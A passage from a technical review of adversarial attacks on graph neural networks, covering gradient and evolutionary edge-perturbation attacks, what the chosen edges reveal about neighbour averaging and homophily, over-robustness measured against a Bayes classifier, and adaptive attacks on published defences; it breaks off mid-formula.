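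where $f$ falls as the network makes more mistakes and $\eta_t$ is the step size. The projection $\Pi$ clips every value to the range from 0 to 1. If the total is still over the budget, it first subtracts the same amount from every value, choosing the amount so that the clipped values add up to exactly the budget.

The attack turns the resulting list of fractions into a graph by treating each fraction as a probability, drawing 20 random sets of changes, and keeping the most damaging set that stays within the budget.

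Changing 5% of Cora's edges with PGD raised the error of a fixed GCN from 18.2% to 28.0%, while changing them with Metattack raised it to only 22.7%. To attack models that can retrain, Xu and colleagues alternate between updating the weights to resist the attack and updating the attack. This version raised the error to 30.8% on Cora, compared with 29.6% for Metattack, and the two were almost equal on Citeseer. They caution that their retraining may have produced poor weights.

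Standard PGD needs the model's weights, but an attacker without them can run it on a surrogate model. Unlike Nettack and Metattack, which are greedy and cannot undo earlier choices, PGD can lower a value that it raised earlier. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) combines PGD with Metattack in Meta-PGD, which computes Metattack's meta-gradients on a relaxed graph so that it can revise early decisions.

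### Where gradient and greedy attacks fall short

A relaxed graph contains edges of partial strength, which no real graph has, and the gradient there may not predict the effect of adding or removing a whole edge. Edge changes also interact. *EvA* (Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and colleagues, 2025) shows pairs of edges where changing either one alone lowers the loss but changing both raises it. The gradient measures the effect of each change separately, so it misses this interaction.

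The alternative, EvA, uses no gradients. It starts with many random lists of edges to change and measures the network's accuracy under each. It keeps the most damaging lists, combines parts of them, makes random alterations, and repeats. On average it lowered accuracy about 11% further than the best earlier attack, which was usually PRBCD, a version of PGD that saves memory by working on a random block of edges at a time. In attacks on a single node's label, PRBCD did better when changing one edge and EvA did better when changing two or more, as one would expect if interactions between edges are the problem. With up to ten changes on Cora-ML, PRBCD failed on 16 nodes and EvA on two.

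The choice of loss matters at least as much as the search method. When EvA's basic search used the standard training loss, changing 5% of the edges left a Cora-ML network 78.9% accurate. When the same search used accuracy itself, the network was left 54.0% accurate. The standard loss keeps growing as the network becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attacker who follows it uses up edge changes on nodes that the network already misclassifies. EvA must run the network many times, which a real attacker may not be able to do.

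An attack that works on one kind of graph can fail on another. Ngo and colleagues ranked seven attacks, including a crude baseline that picks edges based on the nodes' degrees and features. Nettack ranked best on homophilous graphs but second worst on heterophilous ones, where linked nodes usually belong to different classes. On Squirrel, a heterophilous graph, Nettack fooled a fixed GCN 1.9% of the time by changing one edge, while PRBCD fooled it 69.9% of the time. The baseline also beat Nettack on Squirrel. Nettack may do poorly on such graphs because its linear surrogate is a poor copy of what a GCN learns from them.

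Graph size is a harder limit for most of these methods. On a citation graph with 169,343 papers, a full matrix of gradients would have about 29 billion entries. Ngo and colleagues gave each attack up to 120 hours on this graph, and only three of the seven finished. Nettack and PGD were not among them.

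## What graph attacks reveal about graph networks

A graph convolutional network averages each node's data with its neighbours' data, so an attacker can change the result a lot by linking the node to one with an extreme value. The edges that attackers choose are therefore evidence about how these networks use neighbours' data, although some of the patterns in those edges come from the attack method instead.

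### The weakness of averaging

Suppose a graph network classifies a node correctly when the mean of its score and its neighbours' scores is positive. The node and its two neighbours each score +1. If an attacker links the node to two others that score −3, the mean falls from +1 to −0.6. The median, or middle value, would still be +1. It would turn negative only after a third such link, when the two middle values are −3 and +1 and their average is −1. If the node had twenty neighbours scoring +1, the attacker would need to add eight links to make the mean negative and 21 to make the median negative. Removing the original links would not change the mean or the median, because every remaining score would still be +1.

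Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, blame the success of graph attacks on this averaging. They measure it by the breakdown point, a standard tool for studying how outliers affect statistics. If a node combines $n$ values, including its own, and $m$ is the smallest number of added values that can push the result arbitrarily far, the breakdown point is

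$$\frac{m}{n+m}.$$

One unlimited value is enough to overwhelm a mean, so $m=1$. For a median, $m=n$, which gives the highest possible breakdown point, one half. But real features have limits, and the breakdown point does not explain why twenty neighbours protect a node better than two, since one unlimited value would overwhelm the mean in both cases.

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and tested every way of adding or removing a single link at each node. Adding a link could change the prediction for 79.57% of the nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer, while removing one could change it for only about 14% in each. The predicted label changed even for a Cora node that had 12 links and shared its class with every node within two steps. Because the test covered all nodes, some of these predictions were already wrong before the attack.

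They then replaced only the weighted mean with a median and attacked 1,000 test nodes with Nettack, allowing one to five changes. Their robustness score, which gives more weight to accuracy when more changes are allowed, rose from 14% to 31% of its maximum on Cora and from 8% to 25% on PubMed, a larger citation graph. Clean accuracy barely changed. Averaging is therefore part of the problem, but even with the median, the score stayed below a third of its maximum. Nettack also chose its edges using a surrogate model that averages, so an attack designed for the median might do more damage.

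### Which edges attacks choose

*How does Heterophily Impact the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2021) examines the attacks that succeeded when Nettack could change one link per target. Three of the graphs are homophilous citation networks. In the other two, a Facebook friendship network (FB100) and a network of patents (Snap), a node's links are weak evidence of its class or tend to join it to nodes of different classes.

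| Graph | Successful attacks | Share that added a link | Share that made true classes more mixed | Share that did so by the GCN's predicted classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 150 | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| PubMed | 153 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Citeseer | 121 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| FB100 | 112 | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Snap | 51 | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The preference for adding links is weaker evidence than it looks. A typical node in this version of Cora has about four links and nearly 2,500 missing ones, so an attacker choosing at random would also add a link more than 99% of the time. The same imbalance affects Chen and colleagues' exhaustive test, which compared the best of thousands of additions with the best of a few removals. The worked example gives a better reason to expect additions. Removing a neighbour that supports the node's class only takes away that support, while a new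 neighbour can add evidence for another class.

Huijun Wu and colleagues reported in 2019 that attacks tend to link nodes with dissimilar features. Chen and colleagues rely on this finding when they treat added neighbours as outliers. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks* (2020), a later study of Nettack, also looked for patterns in the changes the attack makes, as a step towards detecting attacks.

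Attacks also favour nodes with few links, at both ends of the new edge. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks*, derive this from the GCN's weights. If $n_u$ and $n_v$ are the numbers of neighbours of the target $u$ and the other node $v$, each counting the node itself, they score a new link by

$$\frac{\text{dissimilarity}(u,v)}{\sqrt{(n_u+1)(n_v+1)}}.$$

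The denominator comes from the weight that a GCN gives each link, which is larger when either node has few links. Fang and colleagues prove that it helps the attacker when either node has few links, for a one-layer GCN on a homophilous graph where each node's features state its class. On FB100 and Snap, which the proof does not cover, Zhu and colleagues found that nearly all the nodes Nettack linked to its targets had only one or two links, and none had more than five.

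### Homophily and vulnerability

Links between dissimilar nodes are harmful because the network has learned weights that work when linked nodes are similar. Zhu and colleagues proved a version of this for a two-layer GCN without ReLUs, in which each node's features are a noisy record of its class. On a sufficiently homophilous graph, a single change increases the attacker's loss only if it reduces homophily around the target, either by linking nodes of different classes or by removing a link between nodes of the same class. Many changes that reduce homophily still have no effect on the prediction. Changing the target's own links does more harm than changing links farther away.

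The rule can reverse when most links join different classes. For example, suppose there are five classes, the target has 10 links, and the node at the other end has 20. If fewer than about 8% of each node's neighbours share its class, only changes that increase homophily are harmful. A well-connected node passes on mostly its neighbours' features, and in such a graph most of those neighbours belong to other classes. Linking the target to a well-connected node of its own class therefore adds evidence for the wrong class. If either node has few enough links, the original rule still applies. Nettack always chose poorly connected nodes on FB100 and Snap, so the experiments did not test the reversed case.

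On those two graphs, many of the harmful links joined nodes of the same true class. The GCN had misclassified the added node, which then influenced the target according to its predicted class rather than its true one. This is a small example of an attack revealing what a network has learned, although Nettack makes this result likely by choosing links that raise a similar network's score for a wrong class.

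If the trouble comes from mixing a node's own evidence with its neighbours', keeping the two apart should help. Zhu and colleagues prove that giving the node's own features more weight reduces the damage in their simplified setting. GraphSAGE, which keeps a node's own features separate from its neighbours' average, offers a partial test. Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) report attacks on it in *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*. When Metattack changed 10% of Cora's edges, GraphSAGE lost 5.9 percentage points of accuracy and the GCN lost 9.0. GraphSAGE also lost less on two of the other three graphs, but more on PubMed. The paper calls GraphSAGE highly vulnerable because its accuracy under attack was low, but its accuracy was also lower without an attack.

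Wu and colleagues also generated artificial graphs in which between 0% and 10% of each node's links led outside its community. They conclude that training on very regular graphs makes a GCN less robust, but the results are erratic. After Nettack made four changes, accuracy was 15% when no links crossed between communities, 10% when 4% did, 93% when 6% did, and 71% when 10% did. The jump from 10% to 93% is hard to attribute to such a small difference in regularity.

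### Patterns that come from the attack

Wu and colleagues compared the edges that attacks had changed with the unchanged ones, using ten measures of graph structure. Betweenness measures how often the shortest paths between other nodes pass through a node. Eigenvector centrality is high for nodes whose neighbours are themselves well connected, and the clustering coefficient measures how often a node's neighbours link to each other. Each figure below is the average for changed edges divided by the average for unchanged ones:

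| Measure | Metattack | Nettack | Random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of links | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Betweenness | 4.9 | 6.1 | 2.5 |
| Eigenvector centrality | 4.5 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| Clustering coefficient | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Random changes shift all four measures in the same direction as the attack does, but less. A new link between distant parts of a graph creates a shortcut even when it is added at random, so we can tell which changes the attack favors only by comparing its effects with those of random changes.

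The first row seems to contradict the preference for nodes with few links. Part of the reason may be that every added link raises the link count of both nodes it joins, and here Nettack could make four changes around each target. The comparison also averages over both ends of an edge, which can hide a node with few links at one end.

Different attacks leave different traces in the graph. In *DeepInsight*, Zhu, Shan and colleagues (2021) trained a classifier to recognise which of three attacks had altered the graph around each target, using measures of that part of the graph. The classifier scored above 0.92, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Even a single measure identified altered samples with accuracy above 75% for Nettack, around 90% for Metattack, and up to 98% for GradArgmax, which changes the links with the largest gradients. This suggests that the attacks don't all expose the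 same weakness in the network, because they would then probably be harder to tell apart.

Metattack has the most distinctive pattern, concentrating its changes on links to training nodes. On Cora, with 10% of the nodes in the training set, more than 95% of its changes involved at least one training node, compared with about 19% expected for random changes. When the number of changed links equalled a quarter of the links in the original graph, on average only 42% of a training node's neighbours shared its class, compared with 70% for other nodes.

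These changes cause most of the damage. A version of Metattack restricted to links that touch training nodes worked about as well as the original, while a version restricted to all other links did much worse. A GCN trained on the same altered graph was far more accurate when it learned from the validation nodes instead of the training nodes. The attack had corrupted what a model would learn from one training set, but left much of the graph's information intact for models trained on different nodes. An attacker who expected this swap could also target the validation nodes.

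The pattern disappears when the attacker doesn't know which nodes the network will train on. In one such attack, which also uses gradients, about 80% of the changes touched no training node, almost exactly the share expected by chance. Metattack's pattern is therefore better explained by the fact that it is a poisoning attack, which can affect the weights most around the training nodes, than by any inherent sensitivity of graph networks around those nodes.

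### Attacks on whole graphs

Some graph networks classify an entire graph, such as a molecule, instead of its nodes. *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Classification via Bayesian Optimisation* (Wan, Kenlay and colleagues, 2021) attacks such networks using only the probabilities they return. The method fits a simple model to the results of earlier attempts and uses it to choose which edge to try next. On COLLAB, a set of scientific collaboration networks, the method cut a GCN's accuracy from 79.7% to 35.4%, while random search cut it only to 67.0%. On PROTEINS, random search alone cut accuracy from 71.7% to 19.5%, so a successful attack there is weak evidence of which edges matter.

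Wan and colleagues found that the changed edges tended to cluster together, often sharing a node. On IMDB-M, a set of film collaboration graphs, attacks on a GCN often merged communities or removed edges inside them. Attacks on a graph isomorphism network (GIN), which adds up neighbours' values instead of averaging them, tended to strengthen communities by adding edges inside them and removing edges between them. Since the graphs came from the same collection, the contrast probably reflects a difference between the two networks. But the researchers identified these patterns by looking at examples and did not count how often each occurred.

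Poorly connected nodes also mattered in a test on a fake news detector. Each graph was a Twitter discussion, and the attacker could only add new accounts that replied to or retweeted existing ones. The successful attacks connected new accounts to those at the edge of the discussion, and almost never to the original tweet. They reduced the detector's effectiveness by about a third.

### Networks that should be able to count

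Attacks probe graph networks most clearly on tasks with an exact answer, such as counting triangles. Ordinary graph networks cannot count triangles in general, because they always give identical results for some graphs with different numbers of triangles. Researchers have designed more powerful networks to overcome this, including PPGN, which can provably count patterns of three nodes, and I²-GNN, which can provably count patterns of four. These proofs guarantee that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them.

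Campi, Gosch and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of Graph Neural Networks Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness*, tested what the trained networks had learned. They generated 5,000 random graphs of 30 nodes, trained both networks to count patterns in them, and attacked graphs that the networks had counted correctly. The attack proceeds one edge at a time:

1. It tries adding or removing different edges, and updates the true count for each altered graph with an exact algorithm.
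2. It keeps the changes that make the network's error largest.
3. It repeats this until it has used its budget, which ranged from 1% to 25% of the average number of edges.

An attack succeeded if the network's answer, rounded to a whole number, became wrong and its error more than doubled. In a stricter version, every change had to leave the true count the same. The table summarises success over all the budgets, where 0 means that no attack worked and 1 means that every attack worked even at the smallest budget:

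| Pattern | PPGN, any change | PPGN, same count | I²-GNN, any change | I²-GNN, same count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Ring of four nodes | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| Ring of four with one diagonal | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.41 |

PPGN's failures on four-node patterns don't contradict its theory, which covers only three-node patterns. I²-GNN, however, could in principle count both rings but often failed after small changes to the graph. Both networks did much better on triangles, and I²-GNN withstood every attack that left the triangle count unchanged. Many of the successful attacks also worked on copies of the network trained from different random starts, so not all of them depended on one particular training run.

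The altered graphs tended to have unusual counts or more edges than the training graphs, which suggests that the networks had learned rules that hold only for graphs like those they were trained on. Campi and colleagues checked this without an attack by training on sparse 10-node graphs and testing on dense ones. I²-GNN's average error in counting rings of four rose from 0.035 to 2.16. Retraining only its last layers on dense graphs cut the error to 0.19, still about seven times the error of a network trained entirely on dense graphs. Most of the failure therefore came from the last layers, which turn the network's internal description of a graph into a count, but the description itself was also worse.

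This experiment is more informative than other attacks because an exact algorithm gives the right answer after every change, and the proof establishes in advance what the network should be able to do. The attacks show that training did not find the general solution, but not what rule the network uses instead.

### Comparison with the explanations for image networks

Attacks on neighbour averaging resemble those explained by the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, since in both cases an attacker adds up contributions that push in the same direction. An image attack adds thousands of tiny contributions and gets stronger with more pixels, but a graph attack may need only one large contribution, and nodes with more neighbours are harder to attack.

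Homophily resembles the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. The classes of a node's neighbours are useful evidence on ordinary data, but an attacker can make them point to the wrong class with a few changes to the graph. Unlike those patterns, though, this is evidence that people would use too. The experiments on homophily therefore support the general idea that networks fail by relying on useful but fragile evidence, but they do not involve hidden patterns like those in photographs. Relabelling attacked graphs would be a more direct test.

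Metattack and the counting experiments both show that training matters. The evidence on size and data is weaker. Wu and colleagues found that, with a fixed training set, adding layers to a GCN first raised and then lowered its accuracy under Metattack. When they enlarged the training set along with the network, accuracy kept rising. On Cora, more training data also helped networks of the same depth. This fits the theory that robust learning needs more data, but adding layers alone did not reliably make a network more robust.

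Superposition occurs in graph networks. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (Pertl, Xuanyuan and Liò, 2025) measured how far features share directions in GCNs, GINs and graph attention networks, which learn how much weight to give each neighbour. The overlap changed with the width of the network, and the graph's structure affected which node features overlapped. Overlap alone does not establish that attacks exploit it. A test would have to vary the overlap while keeping the graph and the averaging the same, then attack each network with the same budget, much as Gorton and Lewis did with their toy models.

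## Whether an altered graph still means the same

An attack on a graph network exposes a mistake only if the node's correct class is the same after the change. Since nobody can check a large graph by eye, most studies assume the class is the same if the number of changes is small. This assumption is weaker for graphs than for images because most nodes have few links. In the citation graph Cora, the average paper has 3.9 links, while a limit of 5% of the graph's links lets an attacker make 263 changes and concentrate them on a few papers.

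*Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* found that when an attacker could change 10% or 25% of the links in Cora-ML, many of the nodes misclassified as a result had more link changes than original links.

### A graph model with a known best classifier

Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested the assumption on artificial graphs, where they could calculate a node's most likely class before and after each change. They generated the graphs with the contextual stochastic block model, which adds one node at a time:

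1. It gives the new node one of two classes, with equal probability.
2. It draws the node's features from a Gaussian cloud around the centre of that class. The two centres are $K$ standard deviations apart, so features are more informative when $K$ is larger.
3. It links the node to each earlier node with probability $p$ if they share a class and $q$ if they don't.

They used 1,000 nodes, with $p=0.63\%$ and $q=0.15\%$. A node then has on average about 3.2 neighbours of its own class and 0.7 of the other, as in Cora.

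Because these rules are known exactly, they determine the Bayes classifier, which picks the most likely class. No other method can beat it on average. *Statistical physics analysis of graph neural networks* (2025) uses the same kind of model to measure how close graph networks can come to the best possible accuracy. At $K=1$, the Bayes classifier is 68.4% accurate with the features alone and 91.7% with both features and links.

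Gosch and colleagues used the Bayes classifier as the judge of a node's true class. Let $G$ be the original graph and $G'$ the altered one, and let $f$ and $g$ be the labels that the network and the judge give to the target node. Both definitions require the network to be right at first, so $f(G)=g(G)$. The altered graph is adversarial if

$$g(G')=g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')\neq f(G),$$

and over-robust if

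$$g(G')\neq g(G)\quad\text{and}\quad f(G')=f(G).$$

Over-robustness is the graph version of an image network ignoring a change of class. It occurs when a permitted change to the graph alters the true class of a node the network had classified correctly, but the network's prediction stays the same. A network that gives every node the same label has no adversarial examples, but it makes this error whenever such a change occurs.

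### How few links change the most likely class

The Bayes classifier adds up its evidence as log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of the two classes. Linking the target to a node of the other class changes the log-odds of its original class by

$$\ln\frac{q(1-p)}{p(1-q)}=\ln\frac{0.0015\times0.9937}{0.0063\times0.9985}\approx-1.44.$$

Each such link therefore divides the odds by about 4.2. Removing a link to a node of the target's own class has exactly the same effect. Gosch and colleagues proved that, when $p>q$, these two kinds of edit, made in any order, change the Bayes classifier's answer in the fewest steps.

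If a node has three neighbours of its own class and one of the other, its links contribute $2\times1.44=2.88$ to the log-odds of its class. At $K=1$ its features add 0.5 on average, which brings the total to 3.38, a probability of 97%. Each added link to the other class lowers the total by 1.44, to 1.94, then 0.50, then −0.94. After the third link, the original class has a probability of only 28%, so a network that still predicts it is probably wrong.

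To see how common this is, Gosch and colleagues added links to the other class at every test node until they had used the whole budget. The table gives the share of nodes whose most likely class had changed:

| Links added | $K=0.5$ | $K=1$ | $K=3$ | $K=5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.2% | 9.1% | 1.9% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 31.2% | 25.7% | 6.2% | 0.7% |
| 3 | 53.8% | 46.8% | 14.3% | 1.7% |
| As many as the node already had | 60.0% | 55.4% | 21.9% | 3.2% |
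| Two more than the node already had | 100% | 99.4% | 51.7% | 9.1% |
| *Best accuracy from features alone* | 59.0% | 68.4% | 92.6% | 99.3% |

The jump between the two largest budgets comes from the last two links added. If all of a node's neighbours share its class, adding an equal number from the other class balances the links, so the features determine the class. Two more links to the other class subtract 2.88, and at $K=1$ the features outweigh that for fewer than one node in a hundred.

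Zügner and colleagues tested Nettack with the largest budget, but the 99.4% does not mean that nearly all of Nettack's successes were false. Gosch and colleagues always used the whole budget, while a strong attack often fools a network after one or two changes, when most nodes still have their original class. The figures are a problem mainly for claims of robustness. At $K=1$, a network that never changes its answer when an attacker adds three links gives the wrong answer for 47% of the resulting graphs.

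### Measuring over-robustness

For each node, Gosch and colleagues counted how many changes the network's answer survived and divided by the node's number of links. They averaged this over all nodes to get $R(f)$, the usual measure of robustness. They then calculated $R(f,g)$, which counts only the changes that leave the true class intact. The share of robustness that is really over-robustness is

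$$R^{\text{over}}=1-\frac{R(f,g)}{R(f)}.$$

Suppose a network's answer stays the same through four changes to a node, but the node's true class changes at the third. Only the first two changes count as robustness, so $R^{\text{over}}$, the fraction that doesn't count, would be 50% for that node alone.

They tested whether label propagation reduces over-robustness. This method ignores features and spreads the known labels along the links, so that each node repeatedly takes on a weighted mixture of its neighbours' labels. To combine it with a GCN, they used the network's predictions as starting labels for the nodes without known ones. The budget in these results equals the node's number of links:

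| | GCN, $K=0.5$ | GCN with label propagation, $K=0.5$ | GCN, $K=2$ | GCN with label propagation, $K=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without an attack | 71.5% | 86.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| Over-robustness, links to the most similar nodes of the other class | 30.3% | 20.9% | 14.1% | 10.3% |
| Over-robustness, links to random nodes of the other class | 29.2% | 20.0% | 11.1% | 8.2% |
| Over-robustness, Nettack | 11.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
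| Over-robustness, GR-BCD (a greedy gradient attack on the network itself) | 7.6% | 1.9% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The 30.3% comes from a deliberately weak attack, which links the target to nodes of the other class whose features are most similar to its own. The Bayes classifier is given those nodes' labels, so it counts each new link as evidence for the other class. The GCN receives only features and links, and by their features the new neighbours resemble nodes of the target's own class. Much of this over-robustness therefore comes from the missing labels, which is why label propagation helps. The GCN was also a poor classifier at $K=0.5$, where the best possible accuracy is 90.3% and label propagation alone reached 89.2%.

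With informative features and a strong attack, over-robustness almost disappears, because the attack fools the GCN before the true class changes. Making the GCN fully robust would bring it back. A network that ignores links is unaffected by any change to them, and 19.2% of its robustness to Nettack at $K=2$ was over-robustness.

The strength of the attack also determines whether the usual measure ranks models correctly. Under Nettack and GR-BCD, the rankings were nearly the same whether or not Gosch and colleagues corrected for changes of class. Under random links to the other class, label propagation looked by far the least robust method, but after the correction it was the most robust for $K$ up to 0.5. Comparisons between models under strong attacks may therefore be sound even when the budget is too large, although the absolute robustness values are not.

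### Accuracy and robustness for a new node

For image networks, Tsipras and colleagues constructed a task on which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. Gosch and colleagues proved that this conflict doesn't arise, by their definitions, when a classifier labels a single node newly added to a graph. They considered classifiers that minimise

$$\mathcal L(f)+\lambda\big[\lambda_1\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(f)+\lambda_2\mathcal L_{\text{over}}(f)\big],$$

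where $\mathcal L(f)$ is the ordinary error rate on the new node, and the other two losses are the probabilities that the budget permits an adversarial or an over-robust graph. The weights can be any numbers that are not negative. The theorem states that every classifier that minimises this sum is a Bayes classifier, and so is as accurate as possible.

A Bayes classifier has the lowest possible ordinary error. It also agrees with the judge, which is itself a Bayes classifier, so it makes neither kind of robustness error. Any classifier that differs from it on graphs that can actually occur has a higher ordinary error, and its total loss is also higher because the other two losses are never negative.

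The theorem assumes that all the existing nodes have known labels, that exact ties between classes have zero probability, and that the classifiers under consideration include a Bayes classifier. Ordinary graph networks may not include one, since they don't take the labels of a node's neighbours as input. The theorem also concerns the true distribution of graphs, so it doesn't show that training on one finite graph would find such a classifier.

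Much of the result follows from how a change of class is defined. In the task of Tsipras and colleagues, the attack shifts thousands of weak features until an unaltered input with the same features would more likely belong to the other class. Under the definition of Gosch and colleagues, most of those attacks would count as changes of class, and the conflict between accuracy and robustness would largely disappear there too.

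Robustness alone is also not enough, because a perfectly robust classifier can have very low accuracy. A separate theorem shows this with a classifier that always gives the opposite of the Bayes classifier's answer. This classifier has no adversarial or over-robust examples, because both definitions cover only nodes that it classified correctly at first.

### The most likely class and the actual class

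The contextual stochastic block model assigns each node a class before it creates any links, so changing a link later changes the best guess about the class but not the class itself. Whether this is realistic depends on the application. A fraudster who buys links to honest accounts is still a fraudster, and a detector that keeps flagging him is right, even if the links make him look honest. But if someone hijacks an honest account and links it to fraudulent ones, the account's true class has changed, and a detector that still classifies it as honest is over-robust. Gosch and colleagues have this second kind of case in mind when they suggest label propagation as a defence.

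Artificial graphs with two classes are also much simpler than real ones. Gosch and colleagues found similar over-robustness in a second graph model, whose degree distribution follows a power law, but the Bayes classifier isn't known for real graphs. On Cora-ML they could only count how many links to a single other class it took to change a GCN's prediction. For papers with one link, the median was over 10. Label propagation reduced the number of extremely robust predictions and lowered accuracy only from 87.1% to 86.7%.

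This resembles the pattern in the artificial graphs, but it is weak evidence of over-robustness. A paper's own words may make its subject clear enough that ten misleading citations should not change the answer. The counting experiments of Campi and colleagues avoid this problem because an exact algorithm gives the right answer, but few practical tasks have such an algorithm.

### Hidden changes can still alter the class

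Several attacks include a test meant to keep their changes unnoticeable, such as Nettack's limit on changes to the degree distribution. This limit does not ensure that nodes keep their true classes. If one link joins two nodes of class A and another joins two nodes of class B, swapping their ends so that each link joins an A to a B leaves all four nodes with as many links as before. Repeating such swaps could make a homophilous graph heterophilous without changing its degree distribution. When Gosch and colleagues switched Nettack's degree test on and off, over-robustness hardly changed.

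Jo, Hwang and colleagues (2025) found in *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* that these tests are also easy to evade. They used PGD to select four times as many candidate links as the budget allowed, then added the ones that affected a given test least. They did this for four tests, based on the nodes' degrees, clustering and similarity to their neighbours. Noticeability scores fell by 64% to 100%, while the attacks' effect on accuracy shrank by at most two percentage points. None of the four tests detected these attacks at the usual 5% significance level until the number of added links exceeded 10% of the number originally in the graph.

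Jo and colleagues propose a learned measure instead. They train a model to distinguish a graph's links from randomly chosen pairs of unlinked nodes, then check how well its scores separate the attacker's links from the original ones. On Cora, with Metattack changing 10% of the links, the measure scored 0.894, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is a better test of whether a defender could spot an attack, but it doesn't show whether a node's class has changed, since a link can look suspicious without changing the class, and a link to a similar-looking node of the other class can change it without looking suspicious.

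### More realistic budgets

One remedy is to limit the changes at each node as well as in the whole graph. *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks* does this with an attack called LR-BCD, which goes through changes to links in order of their expected effect and skips any that would put the node at either end over its limit. On most graphs, each node's limit is half its original number of links, rounded down.

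Under this limit, an attacker could make two changes to the node in the worked example, one fewer than it takes to change its most likely class. But a single added link would change the most likely class of a typical node with two neighbours from each class, so the limit reduces the problem without removing it. The limit is also very strict for nodes with one link, which an attacker could not alter at all.

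Local limits made little difference when the global budget was small. A GCN that was 82.5% accurate on clean Cora-ML fell to 57.4% with a global budget of 10% and no local limits, and to 59.2% with them. At 25%, the figures were 38.0% and 48.5%. Most of the damage at the smaller budget therefore doesn't depend on replacing whole neighbourhoods, which suggests that the loss of accuracy reflects a real weakness in graph networks as well as a test that allows the attacker too many changes.

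Later work has also adopted local limits. Akhondzadeh and colleagues added them to their evolutionary attack in 2025 because an attacker within a global budget could still more than double a node's number of links. *Robustness Verification of Graph Neural Networks Via Lightweight Satisfiability Testing* (2025) pairs global and local budgets of one to five changes. *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* (2025) restricts the attacker to a chosen set of links. It still defines robustness as an unchanged prediction on every permitted graph, so an over-robust network would count as robust.

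Where nodes contain text, an attacker can change that too. *Can LLMs Fool Graph Learning?* (2026) gives its attack, BadGraph, separate budgets for links and text, and proves a bound on how much the attack can change the graph's average homophily. But replacing all of one node's neighbours barely changes an average over thousands of nodes, so the bound doesn't guarantee that any particular node keeps its class.

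Other proposals start from what a real attacker could do. *Unveiling the Threat of Fraud Gangs to Graph Neural Networks* (2024) studies groups of fraudsters who add new nodes to hide themselves from a detector. Members of a group often share neighbours, so setting the limit on new links by adding up the members' links would count the same neighbours several times and make the limit too high. The paper instead bases it on the average number of links in the group and in the whole graph. *Adversarial Robustness of Graph Transformers* (2024) moves from citation graphs to tasks such as detecting fake news, and measures how noticeably its attacks change a graph's meaning.

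Such limits are not yet standard. In their 2026 benchmark, Ngo and colleagues still define the attacker's budget as a number of changes to links or features, though they call it unrealistic to assume that attackers know everything about a model. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) adds that real attackers may be unable to change some links. For example, a fraudster can open new accounts and link them to existing ones, but usually can't delete a link between two strangers.

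## Which defences and tests carry over to graphs

Image researchers came to rely on adaptive attacks to test defences, and on adversarial training and certificates for protection. Adaptive testing works on graphs much as it does on images, but adversarial training and certificates need bigger changes because links are discrete and altering one can affect many nodes.

### Adaptive attacks on seven defences

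In 2022, *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* sorted 49 published defences by how they work. Almost none of the defences' designers had used adaptive attacks. Instead, they usually attacked an ordinary GCN and gave the altered graph to the defended network. Early tests of image defences had a similar weakness and missed gradient masking.

The researchers then designed adaptive attacks on seven defences, usually the most cited of each type. They chose all seven before running any experiments, so they couldn't pick the weak ones. They also tuned each defence's settings in its favour.

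| Defence | How it works | What the attackers did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Jaccard-GCN | Removes links between nodes with dissimilar features | Chose only links that it would keep |
| SVD-GCN | Simplifies the adjacency matrix | Favoured links that survive the simplification |
| ProGNN | Learns new link strengths during training | Attacked several copies trained from different random starts |
| GRAND | Trains on copies of the graph with some nodes' features missing, and rewards consistent answers | Fixed the random choices, and started from a successful attack on ProGNN |
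| GNNGuard | Gives dissimilar neighbours less weight in every layer | Kept the gradient for links that it would filter out |
| RGCN | Gives less weight to uncertain values | Followed its gradient directly, with a small numerical fix |
| Soft-Median-GDC | Replaces the weighted mean with a smooth version of the median | Changed how it measures distance, so that every possible link had a gradient |

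They used two citation graphs, Cora-ML and Citeseer, and attacked both before and after training. Attacks on the whole graph could add or remove links up to 15% of the number in the graph, and attacks on one node could add or remove up to twice as many links as that node had. For whole-graph attacks, their robustness score counts only accuracy above that of a network that ignores links, because below that level ignoring the links would be the better defence.

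The defences' robustness scores were 40% lower on average under adaptive attacks than under attacks copied from a GCN. Under attacks on the whole graph, almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN, and most of the others did about as well. GRAND stayed more robust than the GCN in some settings, but by less than its designers had reported.

The most effective changes for an attacker also depended on the defence. Attacks on undefended networks mostly add links, but removing links was unusually effective against GNNGuard, GRAND and Soft-Median-GDC. A defence designed around the links that Nettack adds may therefore just push attackers towards other changes.

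The researchers published their altered graphs as a quick test for new defences. A defence that fails on any of these graphs is not robust, but passing is only weak evidence of robustness. For example, SVD-GCN would have partly passed a test made from the attacks on the other six defences.

### How attackers get past two filters

Jaccard-GCN compares the words in two linked papers. If $X_u$ and $X_v$ are their sets of words, it removes the link when

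$$J(u,v)=\frac{|X_u\cap X_v|}{|X_u\cup X_v|}$$

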